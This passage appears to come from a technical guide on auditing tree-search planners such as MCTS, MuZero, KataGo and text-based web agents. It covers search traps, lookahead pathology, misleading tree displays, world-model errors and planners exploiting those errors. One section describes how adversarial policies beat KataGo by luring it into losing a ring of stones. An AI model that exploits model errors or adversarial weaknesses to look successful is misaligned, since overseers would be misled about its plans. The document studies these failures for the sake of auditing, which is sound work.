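The auditor should first confirm that the logged seed reproduces the original tree exactly, then rerun the search with perhaps 20 new seeds, removing any randomness from the decision rule and keeping everything else the same. The auditor can then report how often the action and the first few steps of the principal variation each stayed the same. Suppose the action is the same in 17 of the 20 reruns, but the first three steps are the same in only 9. The action is fairly stable, though with so few reruns the true rate could be anywhere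 from about 64% to 95%. The three-step line is one of several the agent might have displayed, so nobody should treat its details as the reason for the action.

When a rerun picks a different action, checking whether that action was in the original tree helps explain the change. If it was absent, the original choice depended on which actions the agent happened to sample. If it was present with a lower value, the change came from further down the tree.

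Rerunning the search also reveals some of the actions the tree left out. Twenty searches with 15 samples each make 300 draws at the root. These have a 95% chance of including an action with a prior of 0.01, but only a 26% chance of including one with a prior of 0.001.

### Short forced losses

A search can visit an action many times and still miss the one continuation that matters. *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010) studies this in chess, using positions it calls search traps. A player falls into a trap by making a move that lets the opponent force a win. The trap's level is the length of that forced win, so a minimax search one step deeper than the level will always find the trap.

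Traps were common in chess. The researchers examined the position after 47 moves, counting both sides' moves, in each of 200 grandmaster games. In about 12% of these positions, the player to move could fall into a trap of level 5 or less. The researchers expect such traps to be very rare in Go, where a game seldom ends abruptly.

They then tested UCT, an older form of Monte Carlo tree search with no policy prior in its selection formula. They gave it as many nodes as minimax would need to find the trap. Values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so the trap move's value should be close to −1. The table gives the results for one position at each level.

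| Level of trap | UCT's value for its best move | UCT's value for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

At levels 5 and 7, UCT still scored the trap move lower, but by a hundredth of a point or less. Someone reading those trees would conclude that the two moves were about equally good, even though the trap move loses by force.

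More simulations did not reliably help. Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap, so that every simulation passed through it, and gave it ten times as many nodes as minimax needed. At level 3, UCT's value estimate soon fell to −1. At level 5, it stayed above −0.15. At level 7, some runs found the forced win after about five times the search minimax needed, but several did not. UCT searched too deep, spending nearly 70% of its time beyond the depth of the level-5 trap and nearly 95% beyond the depth of the level-7 trap.

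This evidence comes from a handful of positions and an old program. Leela's puzzle results show that a search guided by a trained network can do much better, but a prior can steer the search away from the opponent's winning reply, as the waiting times above suggest. Where the rules are known, an auditor can run a short minimax search over every legal move after the action the agent chose. With about 35 legal moves per chess position, searching four moves deep means checking 1.5 million positions, which is easy for a computer. Searching six moves deep means checking 1.8 billion without shortcuts, so this check is practical only for quite short traps.

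### When a longer search chooses worse

Searching longer usually helps when a tree has gaps, but since the 1980s researchers have known of games in which a deeper minimax search picks worse moves, a problem they call look-ahead pathology. It also occurs without an opponent. In *Thinking Too Much*, Luštrek and Bulitko study it in pathfinding, where computer games and robots have to act after a search of limited depth.

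*Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) asks whether UCT also suffers from lookahead pathology. It introduces a family of games in which every position is a win for one side or the other. A losing player has only losing moves, while a winning player has at least one winning move, and each of the other moves loses with a probability called the critical rate. At a critical rate of 0, every move from a winning position keeps the win, and at 1, every winning position has exactly one winning move.

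A small case shows how searching further can hurt. Suppose every position has two moves and the critical rate is 1. The agent has one winning move and one losing move. The table gives the share of positions that are wins for the agent at each depth below them.

| Further moves | After the winning move | After the losing move | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50 |
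| 2 | 50% | 25% | 25 |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 6.25 |

The difference halves with every move, and after ten moves it is a tenth of a percentage point. The number of positions also doubles with every move, so in a broad tree most of them are near the bottom, where the two moves look almost identical. Averaging over them makes the moves harder to tell apart as the search goes deeper, even if the evaluation of each position is perfect.

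Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant c is at least √(N³ / (2 log N)), where N is the number of simulations. For 800 simulations, c would have to be at least about 6,200, whereas Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 in chess, so the experiments are more informative than the theorem. For each combination of settings, Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games up to 50 moves deep, ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 simulations, and divided its accuracy at each budget by its accuracy at 10 simulations. A ratio below 1 means that the longer search chose worse.

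At a critical rate of 1, pathology appeared with every exploration constant, number of moves per position and evaluation method tested. At 0.9, it was clearest in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. Minimax search also showed pathology, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

Real games are less uniform than these. Nguyen and Ramanujan used Stockfish to estimate critical rates in chess and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of the positions they sampled, so parts of chess are unforgiving. But Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) found in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that pathology was not widespread in real games, although it did occur in parts of chess and in some versions of the board game Kalah. They linked it to many moves per position, little similarity between the values of neighbouring positions,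 and an evaluation function with few distinct values. KataGo's strong network also did worse on Husna and Müller's endgame problems when the search became very long, though nobody has shown that the cause was the same.

Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting performance against the search budget before deploying an agent. If a longer search picks a different action, only other evidence, such as an exact solver's solution or the results of executing both actions, can show which one is better.

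### Shrinking a tree for display

Even a search of 100 simulations makes a tree that is too big to take in, so a display has to leave part of it out. For Tug of War, Lam and colleagues show the principal variation along with a graph of the estimated chance of winning for all 20 actions at the root. A reader can use the graph to answer many "why not?" questions quickly, at least about the actions that the ranker selected.

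Bustin and Goldman shrink the tree automatically. They work with an AlphaZero-style planner that drives a simulated car around a curve or through a motorway merge, with a tree of about 100 nodes for each decision. Their method uses entropy, which measures how evenly the search spread its visits. If p(a) is action a's share of the visits at a node, then

H(node) = −Σ p(a) · log₂ p(a) + Σ p(a) · H(child a)

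The first sum is the entropy of the choice at that node, and the second adds the entropy of the subtrees below it. A tree with a single line has an entropy of zero. The program removes whole subtrees to make

H(root) − β · log₂(number of actions) · (number of nodes)

as large as it can, where β sets how strongly it prefers a small tree. Checking every combination of removals would take far too long, so Bustin and Goldman compare four quicker approximate methods. With the largest β they tried, the trees shrank most, but entropy fell by 30% even in the best case. At half that value or less, some of the methods kept the entropy about the same or raised it slightly.

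High entropy is a questionable goal if the tree is meant to explain a choice. Suppose three actions have 80, 10 and 10 visits, with no further branching below them. The entropy is 0.92 bits. Deleting the action with 80 visits leaves two equal actions, which raises the entropy to 1 bit and removes four fifths of the tree. Both terms of the formula improve, even though the deleted action is the one the agent took.

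Something similar happens further down the tree in one of their printed examples from the merge. The figures below are visit counts along the original tree's most visited path, where the car keeps its speed and lane at every step.

| Step | Keep speed and lane, original | Accelerate, original | Keep speed and lane, reduced | Accelerate, reduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 15 | 38 | 15 |
| 2 | 51 | 14 | 16 | 14 |
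| 3 | 36 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

Under the most-visits rule, the reduced tree still implies the right first action, though with a smaller lead. By the third step, it implies that the car planned to accelerate, even though the original search visited that action less than a third as often as keeping speed.

The values can also be wrong after the reduction. In the printed example from the curve, one node has a value of 668.6, although the highest value in the original tree is 93.75. That node originally had a value of 41.79 and 31 visits, and 41.79 × 32 / 2 is 668.6. The software seems to have kept the old total of the returns and divided it by the new, smaller number of visits (adding one to the visit count in each case). Whatever the cause, the displayed value is no longer an average return.

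An auditor can catch all of this by applying the decision rule to both the full and the reduced tree over many decisions and reporting how often the two give the same action. The auditor should also make this comparison for each of the first few steps of the principal variation, and check that the values of the remaining nodes haven't changed. The simplest fix is for the display to keep the original visit counts and values on every node it shows, and to show how many nodes are hidden below each one.

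A display can leave out most of a minimax agent's tree and still include enough to verify its choice. The Tug of War agent's tree has 3,000 leaves. Let v be the value of the action it chose. To prove that this action is worth at least v, the display has to include all 10 of the opponent's replies, one good answer to each, and all 3 replies to each answer, or 30 leaves in total. To prove that another action is worth no more than v, it needs only one strong reply by the opponent, the agent's 5 possible answers, and one strong reply to each answer, or 5 leaves. The 19 other actions therefore need 95 leaves. Together, these 125 leaves, about 4% of the original, are enough for anyone to confirm that the minimax rule selects that action from the 20 that the ranker kept.

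## Checking the tree's predictions against the environment

Those 125 leaves show that the agent's choice follows from its leaf scores, but the scores may be wrong. Before testing them against the environment, an auditor needs to know what each node predicts. A node in AlphaZero's tree is a position that anyone can set up on a board. A node in a web agent's tree may be a written description of the page that a click would open. A node in MuZero's tree is a hidden state, which doesn't have to depict anything.

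### What a MuZero node predicts

Schrittwieser and colleagues, who developed MuZero, wanted its model to have value equivalence, meaning that a sequence of actions should earn the same total reward in the model as in reality when both start from the same situation. Such a model can ignore the scenery in a video game, since scenery earns no points. It can also give the same hidden state to two screens that look different but lead to the same rewards.

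A hidden state should therefore be judged by whether the rewards and values computed from it are accurate. In MuZero, they may not always be accurate. The model learns only from actions the agent took and is trained to predict only five steps ahead, but the search also uses it for actions the agent never took and for longer sequences.

*Visualizing MuZero Models*, an early study by de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), compared two ways of computing hidden states for the same sequence of actions. MuZero either turned every real observation into a hidden state, or did this only for the first observation and predicted the later hidden states. MuZero's training does not require the two resulting paths to match, and on Mountain Car, a small task in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill, they ended up in completely different regions of the space of hidden states.

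De Vries and colleagues tested agents that received a real observation only once every so many steps and had to rely on their predictions in between. All the agents still solved Mountain Car with one observation every 10 steps. One agent, trained with a penalty on the difference between its predicted hidden states and those computed from real observations, solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps. A mismatch between these hidden states is therefore weak evidence that the agent's predictions are wrong.

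### Pictures decoded from hidden states

To see what a node represents, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero agents with a decoder, an extra network that turns a hidden state into a picture of the board or screen. The agents played 9×9 Go, Gomoku (in which players try to get five stones in a row) and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The decoder made no consistent difference to how well they played.

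In the board games, the pictures were accurate a few steps ahead and blurry at 20 steps. The Atari pictures were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the decoder could not draw the ball even from a hidden state computed directly from the real screen.

The agent was probably still tracking the ball, since it would be hard to average about 359 points otherwise. When Guei and colleagues gave the decoder less weight in training, the Breakout pictures were mostly wrong, but the agent averaged 382 points. The decoder is a second network, so its picture of a node can be wrong even when the node is good enough for planning. A decoder that has learned what screens usually look like could also draw a ghost in its usual place when the hidden state contains no information about the ghost. An auditor can use the pictures to find suspicious nodes but needs rewards and values to test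 them.

Guei and colleagues measured those errors as well, on 500 games from the end of training and 500 from the beginning. They compared the network's outputs after a series of predicted steps with its outputs for the real observation at the same point. Errors generally grew with the number of steps, though in Breakout and Ms. Pacman they levelled off after about 100 steps. Errors were larger on the early games, which contain situations that the finished agent rarely meets.

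### Nodes after the end of the game

Some nodes in MuZero's search trees don't correspond to any real game state. One of the Gomoku trees includes a stone placed on an occupied point. In another branch, the simulation continues after Black has won, and White also completes five in a row.

The extra White stones did not change the value, which still showed a win for Black. MuZero's developers intended this. During training, they treat the end of a game as a state that continues forever with the same value, so that the network learns to keep predicting the same result. Guei and colleagues continued 500 finished Gomoku games for 100 imaginary steps and found that the values stayed accurate for about the first 10. Nodes past the end of the game become more common as the game nears its end and in larger trees.

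An auditor executing a line should therefore stop when the real game ends and compare the predicted value with the result. The display should stop there too. Otherwise, a reader could mistake White's five in a row, completed after the game has ended, for a threat that Black overlooked.

### When averaging offsets value errors

Averaging over many nodes can cancel errors in their value estimates, but only if some estimates are too high and others too low. Suppose the true value of a position is 0.5, and the estimates from four nodes are 0.8, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3. Each is off by 0.1 to 0.3, but their average is 0.5. If all four were 0.2 too high, the average would also be 0.2 too high.

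Guei and colleagues looked for this effect by averaging the predicted values over 15 or 30 consecutive steps and comparing them with the averages for the real observations. In Go, the averages had much smaller errors than the individual predictions, probably because the network sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated. In Gomoku, the errors levelled off. In Pong, averaging made no difference, which suggests that the errors are mostly in the same direction.

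This experiment followed the moves actually played, so it only approximates a search tree, which also averages over moves the agent considered and rejected. Still, the result matters for displays of a principal variation, which show single nodes whose values may be poor even when the average at the root is good. An auditor should report the error in single-node values separately from the error in the root average.

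Longer searches don't always help, so averaging doesn't always work. Guei and colleagues found that more simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku and made no difference in Pong, where the agent already played almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a milder version of this pattern with larger networks. In Go, their learned model performed about as well as AlphaZero's exact rules, even when the search ran 100 times longer than in training. Across the Atari games, scores stopped improving at around 100 simulations, and much longer searches did slightly worse.

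### Errors on actions the agent rarely takes

He and colleagues tested value equivalence more directly. They start from a real situation, choose a sequence of h actions, and calculate

actual return = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(h−1)·r_(h−1)

predicted return = u₀ + γu₁ + … + γ^(h−1)·u_(h−1)

value prediction error = |actual return − predicted return|

The r's are the rewards the environment gives for those actions, and the u's are the rewards MuZero's model predicts. A value-equivalent model would have an error of zero for every sequence. The definition leaves out the value network's estimate of what happens after the last action, so it tests only the predicted rewards up to and including that action.

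The researchers trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a version of Lunar Lander without randomness, and 20 on Breakout. Training many agents matters because MuZero's results can vary a lot from one run to the next. They also saved copies of each agent at several stages of training.

When the agents followed their usual policy, the errors were close to zero for short sequences and grew steadily with length. The longest sequences had 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths used in training. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced their training data.

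He and colleagues then tried every action sequence of a fixed length, 8 steps in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two games, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three games, the error was larger for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, perhaps because the agents explored less as they settled on a policy.

Models from early in training also made large errors when He and colleagues used them to evaluate the same agent's later policy in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model underrates a better policy, a longer search with that model may never find it.

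To see how the errors affected planning, He and colleagues replaced the value network's estimates with random rollouts inside the model, so the result would depend on the model. They ran this search with the usual policy prior and with a uniform one. The uniform search partly worked in Cart Pole, though far less well than when it used the real environment as its model. It failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, much as Hamrick and colleagues' breadth-first search had.

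Planning with the usual prior beat using the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. To find out why in Cart Pole, He and colleagues compared prediction errors and found that they were smaller for sequences simulated under the usual prior than under a uniform one. A strong prior therefore makes the simulated part of the tree more accurate. But when the agent rejects an unusual action, it may be relying on the least accurate predictions in the tree.

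### Reconciling the two studies

Both studies found that the model's errors grow with depth and are worse in unfamiliar situations. Guei and colleagues concluded that planning corrects many of these errors, while He and colleagues concluded that the errors severely limit how much planning can improve the policy.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose the auditor executes a line of m actions from the tree. The difference between the predicted return and the return the agent actually gets has three parts:

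predicted − actual = reward error + γ^m · state error + γ^m · value error

- Reward error is the total predicted reward along the line minus the total actual reward, with the usual discount.
- State error is the network's value for the imagined state at the end of the line minus its value for the real situation there.
- Value error is the network's value for that real situation minus the average return the agent goes on to earn from it.

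He and colleagues measured reward error, while the averaging experiment measured state error. The two studies also tested different actions. Guei and colleagues mostly followed moves from the agents' own games, on which the model had trained most, while He and colleagues included sequences that no sensible agent would choose. Averaging helped most clearly in Go and Gomoku, which He and colleagues did not study.

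The results are compatible if MuZero's predictions are good enough on lines of play that the prior favours and poor elsewhere. Breakout, the only game in both studies, supports this reading because neither study found a large search with the learned model to be reliable there. But Guei and colleagues did not run their Go agent with a uniform prior, so there is no evidence yet that averaging would correct its estimates for moves the prior neglects.

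### Executing the displayed line

An auditor with a simulator can measure all three parts for any agent. Suppose the delivery robot now earns one point per parcel, with no discount, and its tree shows a line of four actions. The auditor resets the simulator to the root state, executes the four actions without letting the robot replan, and records the points. The auditor then lets the robot continue normally from the end of the line, perhaps 50 times, and averages the results.

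| | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Points after 1 action | 1 | 1 |
| Points after 2 actions | 1 | 1 |
| Points after 3 actions | 2 | 2 |
| Points after 4 actions | 3 | 2 |
| Points still to come | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 4.2 |

The tree overestimated the line by 1.8 points. One point is reward error, because the fourth action did not deliver a parcel. To split the remaining 0.8, the auditor gives the value network the real situation at the end of the line. If the network returns 2.4, then 0.6 is state error (3.0 − 2.4) and 0.2 is value error (2.4 − 2.2). Most of this robot's error comes from the model, so a better value network would hardly help.

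One line proves little, so the auditor should repeat this for many decisions and plot the error against depth and against the probability of the line. Multiplying the prior's probabilities for each of the agent's actions gives a rough measure of how likely a line is. The sample has to include lines the agent rejected, because a planner tends to choose lines whose errors make them look good. The results might look like this, with made-up figures for returns between 0 and 1:

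| Actions executed | Average error, likely lines | Average error, unlikely lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.48 |

Suppose the tree gives a familiar action a value of 0.70 and an unusual one 0.55, based on three-step lines. The gap of 0.15 is smaller than the typical error of 0.21 for unlikely lines, so the tree is poor evidence that the unusual action was worse. A gap of 0.50 would be much stronger evidence.

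Average errors can also make a tree look worse than it is. If every action's value is 0.2 too high, the agent still picks the right action. The auditor should keep the sign of each error. For a sample of decisions, the auditor should also execute the two highest-rated actions from the same situation and count how often the higher-rated one did better.

Chance and opponents complicate the comparison. If the environment is random, the auditor has to execute each line many times. In a two-player game, the auditor has to play the opponent's replies as shown in the tree to test the line, then use a strong opponent to test the value at the end of it. Using a copy of the same agent as that opponent can miss errors that both sides share.

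### Value errors in KataGo

Exact rules remove the reward error and the state error, but the value error remains. KataGo's search never includes an impossible Go position, yet Husna and Müller's endgame problems showed that its value estimates can mislead a long search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found a much larger failure by training a program to beat KataGo. The attacker could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's internal workings. Training it took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then capture the ring. The attacker is otherwise weak enough that amateurs beat it.

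KataGo typically predicted with over 99% confidence that it would win through most of these games. It often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring. A tree saved earlier in the game would have contained only legal positions and faithfully accounted for KataGo's choice, but its central prediction would have been wrong.

More search helped, but not enough. The table includes later results from *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), which tested three defences by training new attackers against each. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, a non-profit that took part in both studies. All the attacks in the table capture a ring, but not all come from the same attacker.

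| Go program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 network | No search | 100% |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 1 million | 82% |
| KataGo, 2022 network | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
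| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The results for 1 million and 10 million visits come from 50 games each, so KataGo's true loss rate at 10 million could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even so, KataGo lost most of the games at 10 million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on a good home computer.

This is probably because the ring is on the board at nearly every leaf. If the value network misjudges the ring, it errs in the same direction throughout the tree, so averaging cannot cancel the error. The search value becomes accurate only when enough simulations reach the capture.

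KataGo's developer had already added positions with rings to the training of the 2023 and 2024 networks. These networks defended well against the original attacker but lost to new versions of it. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that involves no ring, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. This attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but did worse against longer searches. The program with a different type of network used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. It lost too, so the convolutional design can't be the sole cause of the weakness.

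Ordinary tests would probably miss errors like these. Even if a check of 3,000 random positions finds no serious errors, up to about 1 in 1,000 positions could still have one, and an opponent who knows the weakness can reach a bad position in almost every game. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong Go player, learned the ring strategy from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. An auditor should therefore look for errors deliberately, by training an attacker or by collecting positions with rare patterns.

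Exact solvers are useful for the second approach. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) includes a problem in which Black must save a group by letting White capture several stones and then capturing in return. One version of the solver solved it after searching 46,557 nodes. An AlphaZero-style network, scoring positions from −1 to 1, gave White 0.99 in one position from this problem and Black −0.61 in the next. The researchers call such evaluations completely opposite to the truth and suggest that the pattern was too rare in the network's training games.

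### When the nodes are written descriptions

Some language-model agents plan in text. A web agent, for example, proposes several clicks or searches, and a model describes the page each would lead to. A ranker, often another language model, then compares the descriptions and picks an action. The tree is usually one step deep. People can read its nodes without a decoder, but a fluent description can still be wrong.

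*Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) measures how well such descriptions identify the real outcome. The researchers collected 7,730 situations on test websites in which different agents had taken different actions, so they knew where each action led. A model described the result of one action. Another language model, the judge, then saw the description and two real pages, one from that action and one from an alternative, and had to pick the page that matched. It did not see the action or the starting page. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

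| Model that wrote the description | Judge picked the right page |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with no special training | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B, with no special training | 63% |
| WebWorld-8B, trained to predict the page's full structure | 70% |
| WebDreamer-7B, trained to summarise the change | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on this matching task | 81% |

GPT-4o's descriptions were no better than guessing. It is a 2024 model and the others are all small, so the strongest current models may well do better. The researchers trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on the same data to reproduce the full structure of the next page, and it scored only 48%. Most of a page stays the same after a click, so a description can be largely correct and still omit the one change that distinguishes two actions. A description can also identify the right page and still include false details, which the matching score does not measure.

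The new model's descriptions also improved the agent's choices. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, GPT-4o completed 13.9% when it proposed one action at a time and 21.8% when it ranked five proposals. Adding a description of each proposal's outcome raised this to 28.5%, or 11 more tasks. WebWorld's less accurate descriptions had mixed effects on an untrained 7-billion-parameter ranker. They lowered its accuracy from 77.6% to 75.6% when it compared actions two at a time, but raised the share of cases in which it ranked the best of five actions first from 42.8% to 51.5%.

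Planning several steps ahead in text is harder because each description becomes the starting point for the next. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats predicting one step and simulating a usable sequence as separate levels of ability. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested both in *From Word to World*. They trained a small language model to imitate four text environments, let seven agents attempt tasks inside the model, and then replayed the same actions in the real environment, which is the same check as executing a displayed line.

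| Environment | Next state exactly right | Tasks solved in the model | Solved when replayed for real | Solved when the agent works in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 61.5% |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| TextWorld (adventure games) | 70.6% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 30.2% |

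Li and colleagues divide the fourth column by the fifth to get a consistency ratio, which is 0.96 for ALFWorld and 0.67 for WebShop. A low ratio means that an agent does worse by planning in the model than by working in the real environment. An auditor who wants to check the model's predictions should instead compare the third and fourth columns. By that measure, WebShop is fairly good and TextWorld is the worst of the four. GPT-4o-mini solved every TextWorld task in the model, but its actions solved only 69.4% of them when replayed in the real environment. The auditor should also compare results task by task, because even when the totals match, the tasks solved in the model may not be the ones solved in the replay.

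The second column is a poor guide to the others. The TextWorld model got the exact wording right only 70.6% of the time, yet most of its plans worked, partly because the same situation can have several correct descriptions. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) points out that predicted states that closely resemble the real ones can still lead to plans that fail when replayed. It proposes testing whether the agent would make the same decision after reading the predicted state as after reading the real one. This is a good way to find errors that matter to the agent, but it can miss a false description that leaves the agent's choice unchanged and misleads a person who relies on it to approve the action.

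Checking a text node for the action the agent executes takes almost no work, because the software can save the predicted page and compare it with the one that loads. Rejected actions are harder to check, because an auditor can't place an order or delete an account on a live website just to test a prediction. To check those branches, the auditor needs a test copy of the site that can be reset after every action.

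## Testing whether the planner has exploited errors in its model

A planner chooses the sequence of actions it rates highest, and it rates some sequences highly only because its model is wrong about them. The model's errors therefore tend to be larger for the chosen sequence than for a typical one. Researchers call it model exploitation when a planner chooses actions because its model wrongly rates them as good. This can happen without an opponent setting a trap, and measuring the model's average accuracy will not reveal it.

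### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose a planner compares ten equally good plans, and its estimate for each is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The ten estimates are right on average, but the highest of them is about 1.5 points too high. The overrating grows with the number of plans:

| Equally good plans compared | Average overrating of the winner |
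|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 standard deviations |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described this effect in decision analysis, where people rank options by their estimated value. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to planners and gives the rule of thumb that, with N plans and independent errors of standard deviation σ, the winner is overrated by about σ√(2 log N). This estimate is slightly higher than the exact averages in the table.

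The effect is largest when the plans are equally good. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed, in a correction to their original figures, that it shrinks as the plans' true values move apart. With two equally good plans, the winner is overrated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, but by only 0.06 if one plan is better by 3 standard deviations, because the better plan then nearly always wins whatever the errors are.

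The planner chooses the line its model rates highest, so the principal variation, which a display shows first, is also the line most likely to be overrated. An auditor can measure this selection effect by executing both the chosen line and a randomly picked candidate from each of several hundred decisions, then comparing the results with the model's estimates. If the model overrates the random candidates by 0.01 on average and the chosen lines by 0.14, selection accounts for most of the error in the displayed values.

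One correction is to move every estimate towards what is normal for such plans. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains this Bayesian approach. If plans of this kind have true values with mean m and standard deviation τ, the corrected value is

m + (estimate − m) · τ² / (τ² + σ²)

For example, let m be 0.5 and τ be 0.1. A plan with an estimate of 0.80 and an error of 0.2 is corrected to 0.56. A plan with an estimate of 0.70 and an error of 0.05 is corrected to 0.66, so it now ranks higher. If all the errors are the same size, the correction lowers the top plan's value but doesn't change which plan ranks first.

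An auditor could also score the chosen plan with a second model, trained on separate data. This removes the overrating if the two models' errors are independent, but learned models often share errors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which the model is accurate, stable and calibrated, and the analysts estimate the result on data they did not use to make the choice, yet none of the predicted gain is real. The optimised choice falls in a region with little data, where the model is badly wrong, and that region is too small to affect the model's average accuracy.

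### Plans that get worse as the search continues

Tian and colleagues tested whether planners built on three published models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, exploited errors in those models. These models turn pictures of the current situation and the goal into blocks of numbers, then predict how the numbers will change after each group of actions. A plan's predicted distance is the distance between its predicted end and the goal. Its true distance is the same measurement, taken from the picture the simulator produces after executing the plan.

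Their test has four steps:

1. Run the planner once on each problem with its usual budget, and save its current plan after every round of the search.
2. Reset the simulator and execute each saved plan from the start, without replanning.
3. Count the problems that at least one of the saved plans solves.
4. Report the share of those problems that the final plan fails.

The researchers call this share the adversarial rate, after the adversarial examples that cause errors in image classifiers. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM and CEM, success peaked at 0.56 after 11 rounds of search, then fell to 0.39 after the usual 30 and 0.28 after 60. The plans got worse even though their predicted cost, where lower is better, kept falling.

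The planner found a working plan for 122 of the 148 Wall problems at some point in the search, but its final plan failed on 64 of those. Some of the early successes may have been lucky. But in all 61 of the failures where the researchers could compare costs, the model wrongly gave the failing plan a lower cost than the working one, so the planner gave up the working plan.

The table covers all thirteen combinations tested. MPPI, a planner similar to CEM, weights the sampled sequences by their predicted cost. The last two columns give the success rate of the final plan, first for the planner alone and then with a remedy described below.

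| Model, task and planner | Solved at some round | Lost by the end | Adversarial rate | Success alone | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall, MPPI | 111 | 75 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM, Wall, CEM | 122 | 64 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM, Reacher, CEM | 137 | 64 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, MPPI | 110 | 35 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM, Cube, MPPI | 151 | 25 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
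| LeWM, Cube, CEM | 152 | 25 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM, Wall, CEM | 104 | 15 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM, PushT, CEM | 178 | 15 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, CEM | 165 | 12 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM, TwoRoom, MPPI | 185 | 13 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM, PushT, CEM | 48 | 3 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM, PushT, CEM | 46 | 0 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze, CEM | 50 | 0 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

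Seven of the thirteen lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved. Four of the seven are on Wall, where the researchers traced DINO-WM's failures to a mistake in the published training data. In the pictures, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moves one. The model learned both and underestimated how far an action moves the agent, and the planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After further training on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5%.

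The worst figures may therefore reflect a data error more than planning in general. But the model's ordinary accuracy checks had looked normal, so they would not have revealed the error. The researchers report no such mistake for Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, or Reacher, where a two-part arm must reach a set position. On those tasks, the planners lost 16–47% of the solved problems.

### Why the prediction doesn't reveal the failure

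An auditor would like to spot a bad plan without executing it. Tian and colleagues tried several scores for this on problems that CEM had solved at an earlier round. The figures below are the chance that a score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random successful one. A perfect score would get 1, and guessing would get 0.5.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
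| Distance from the predicted end to the nearest training example | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest planned action | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the range of the training data | 0.63 | 0.56 |

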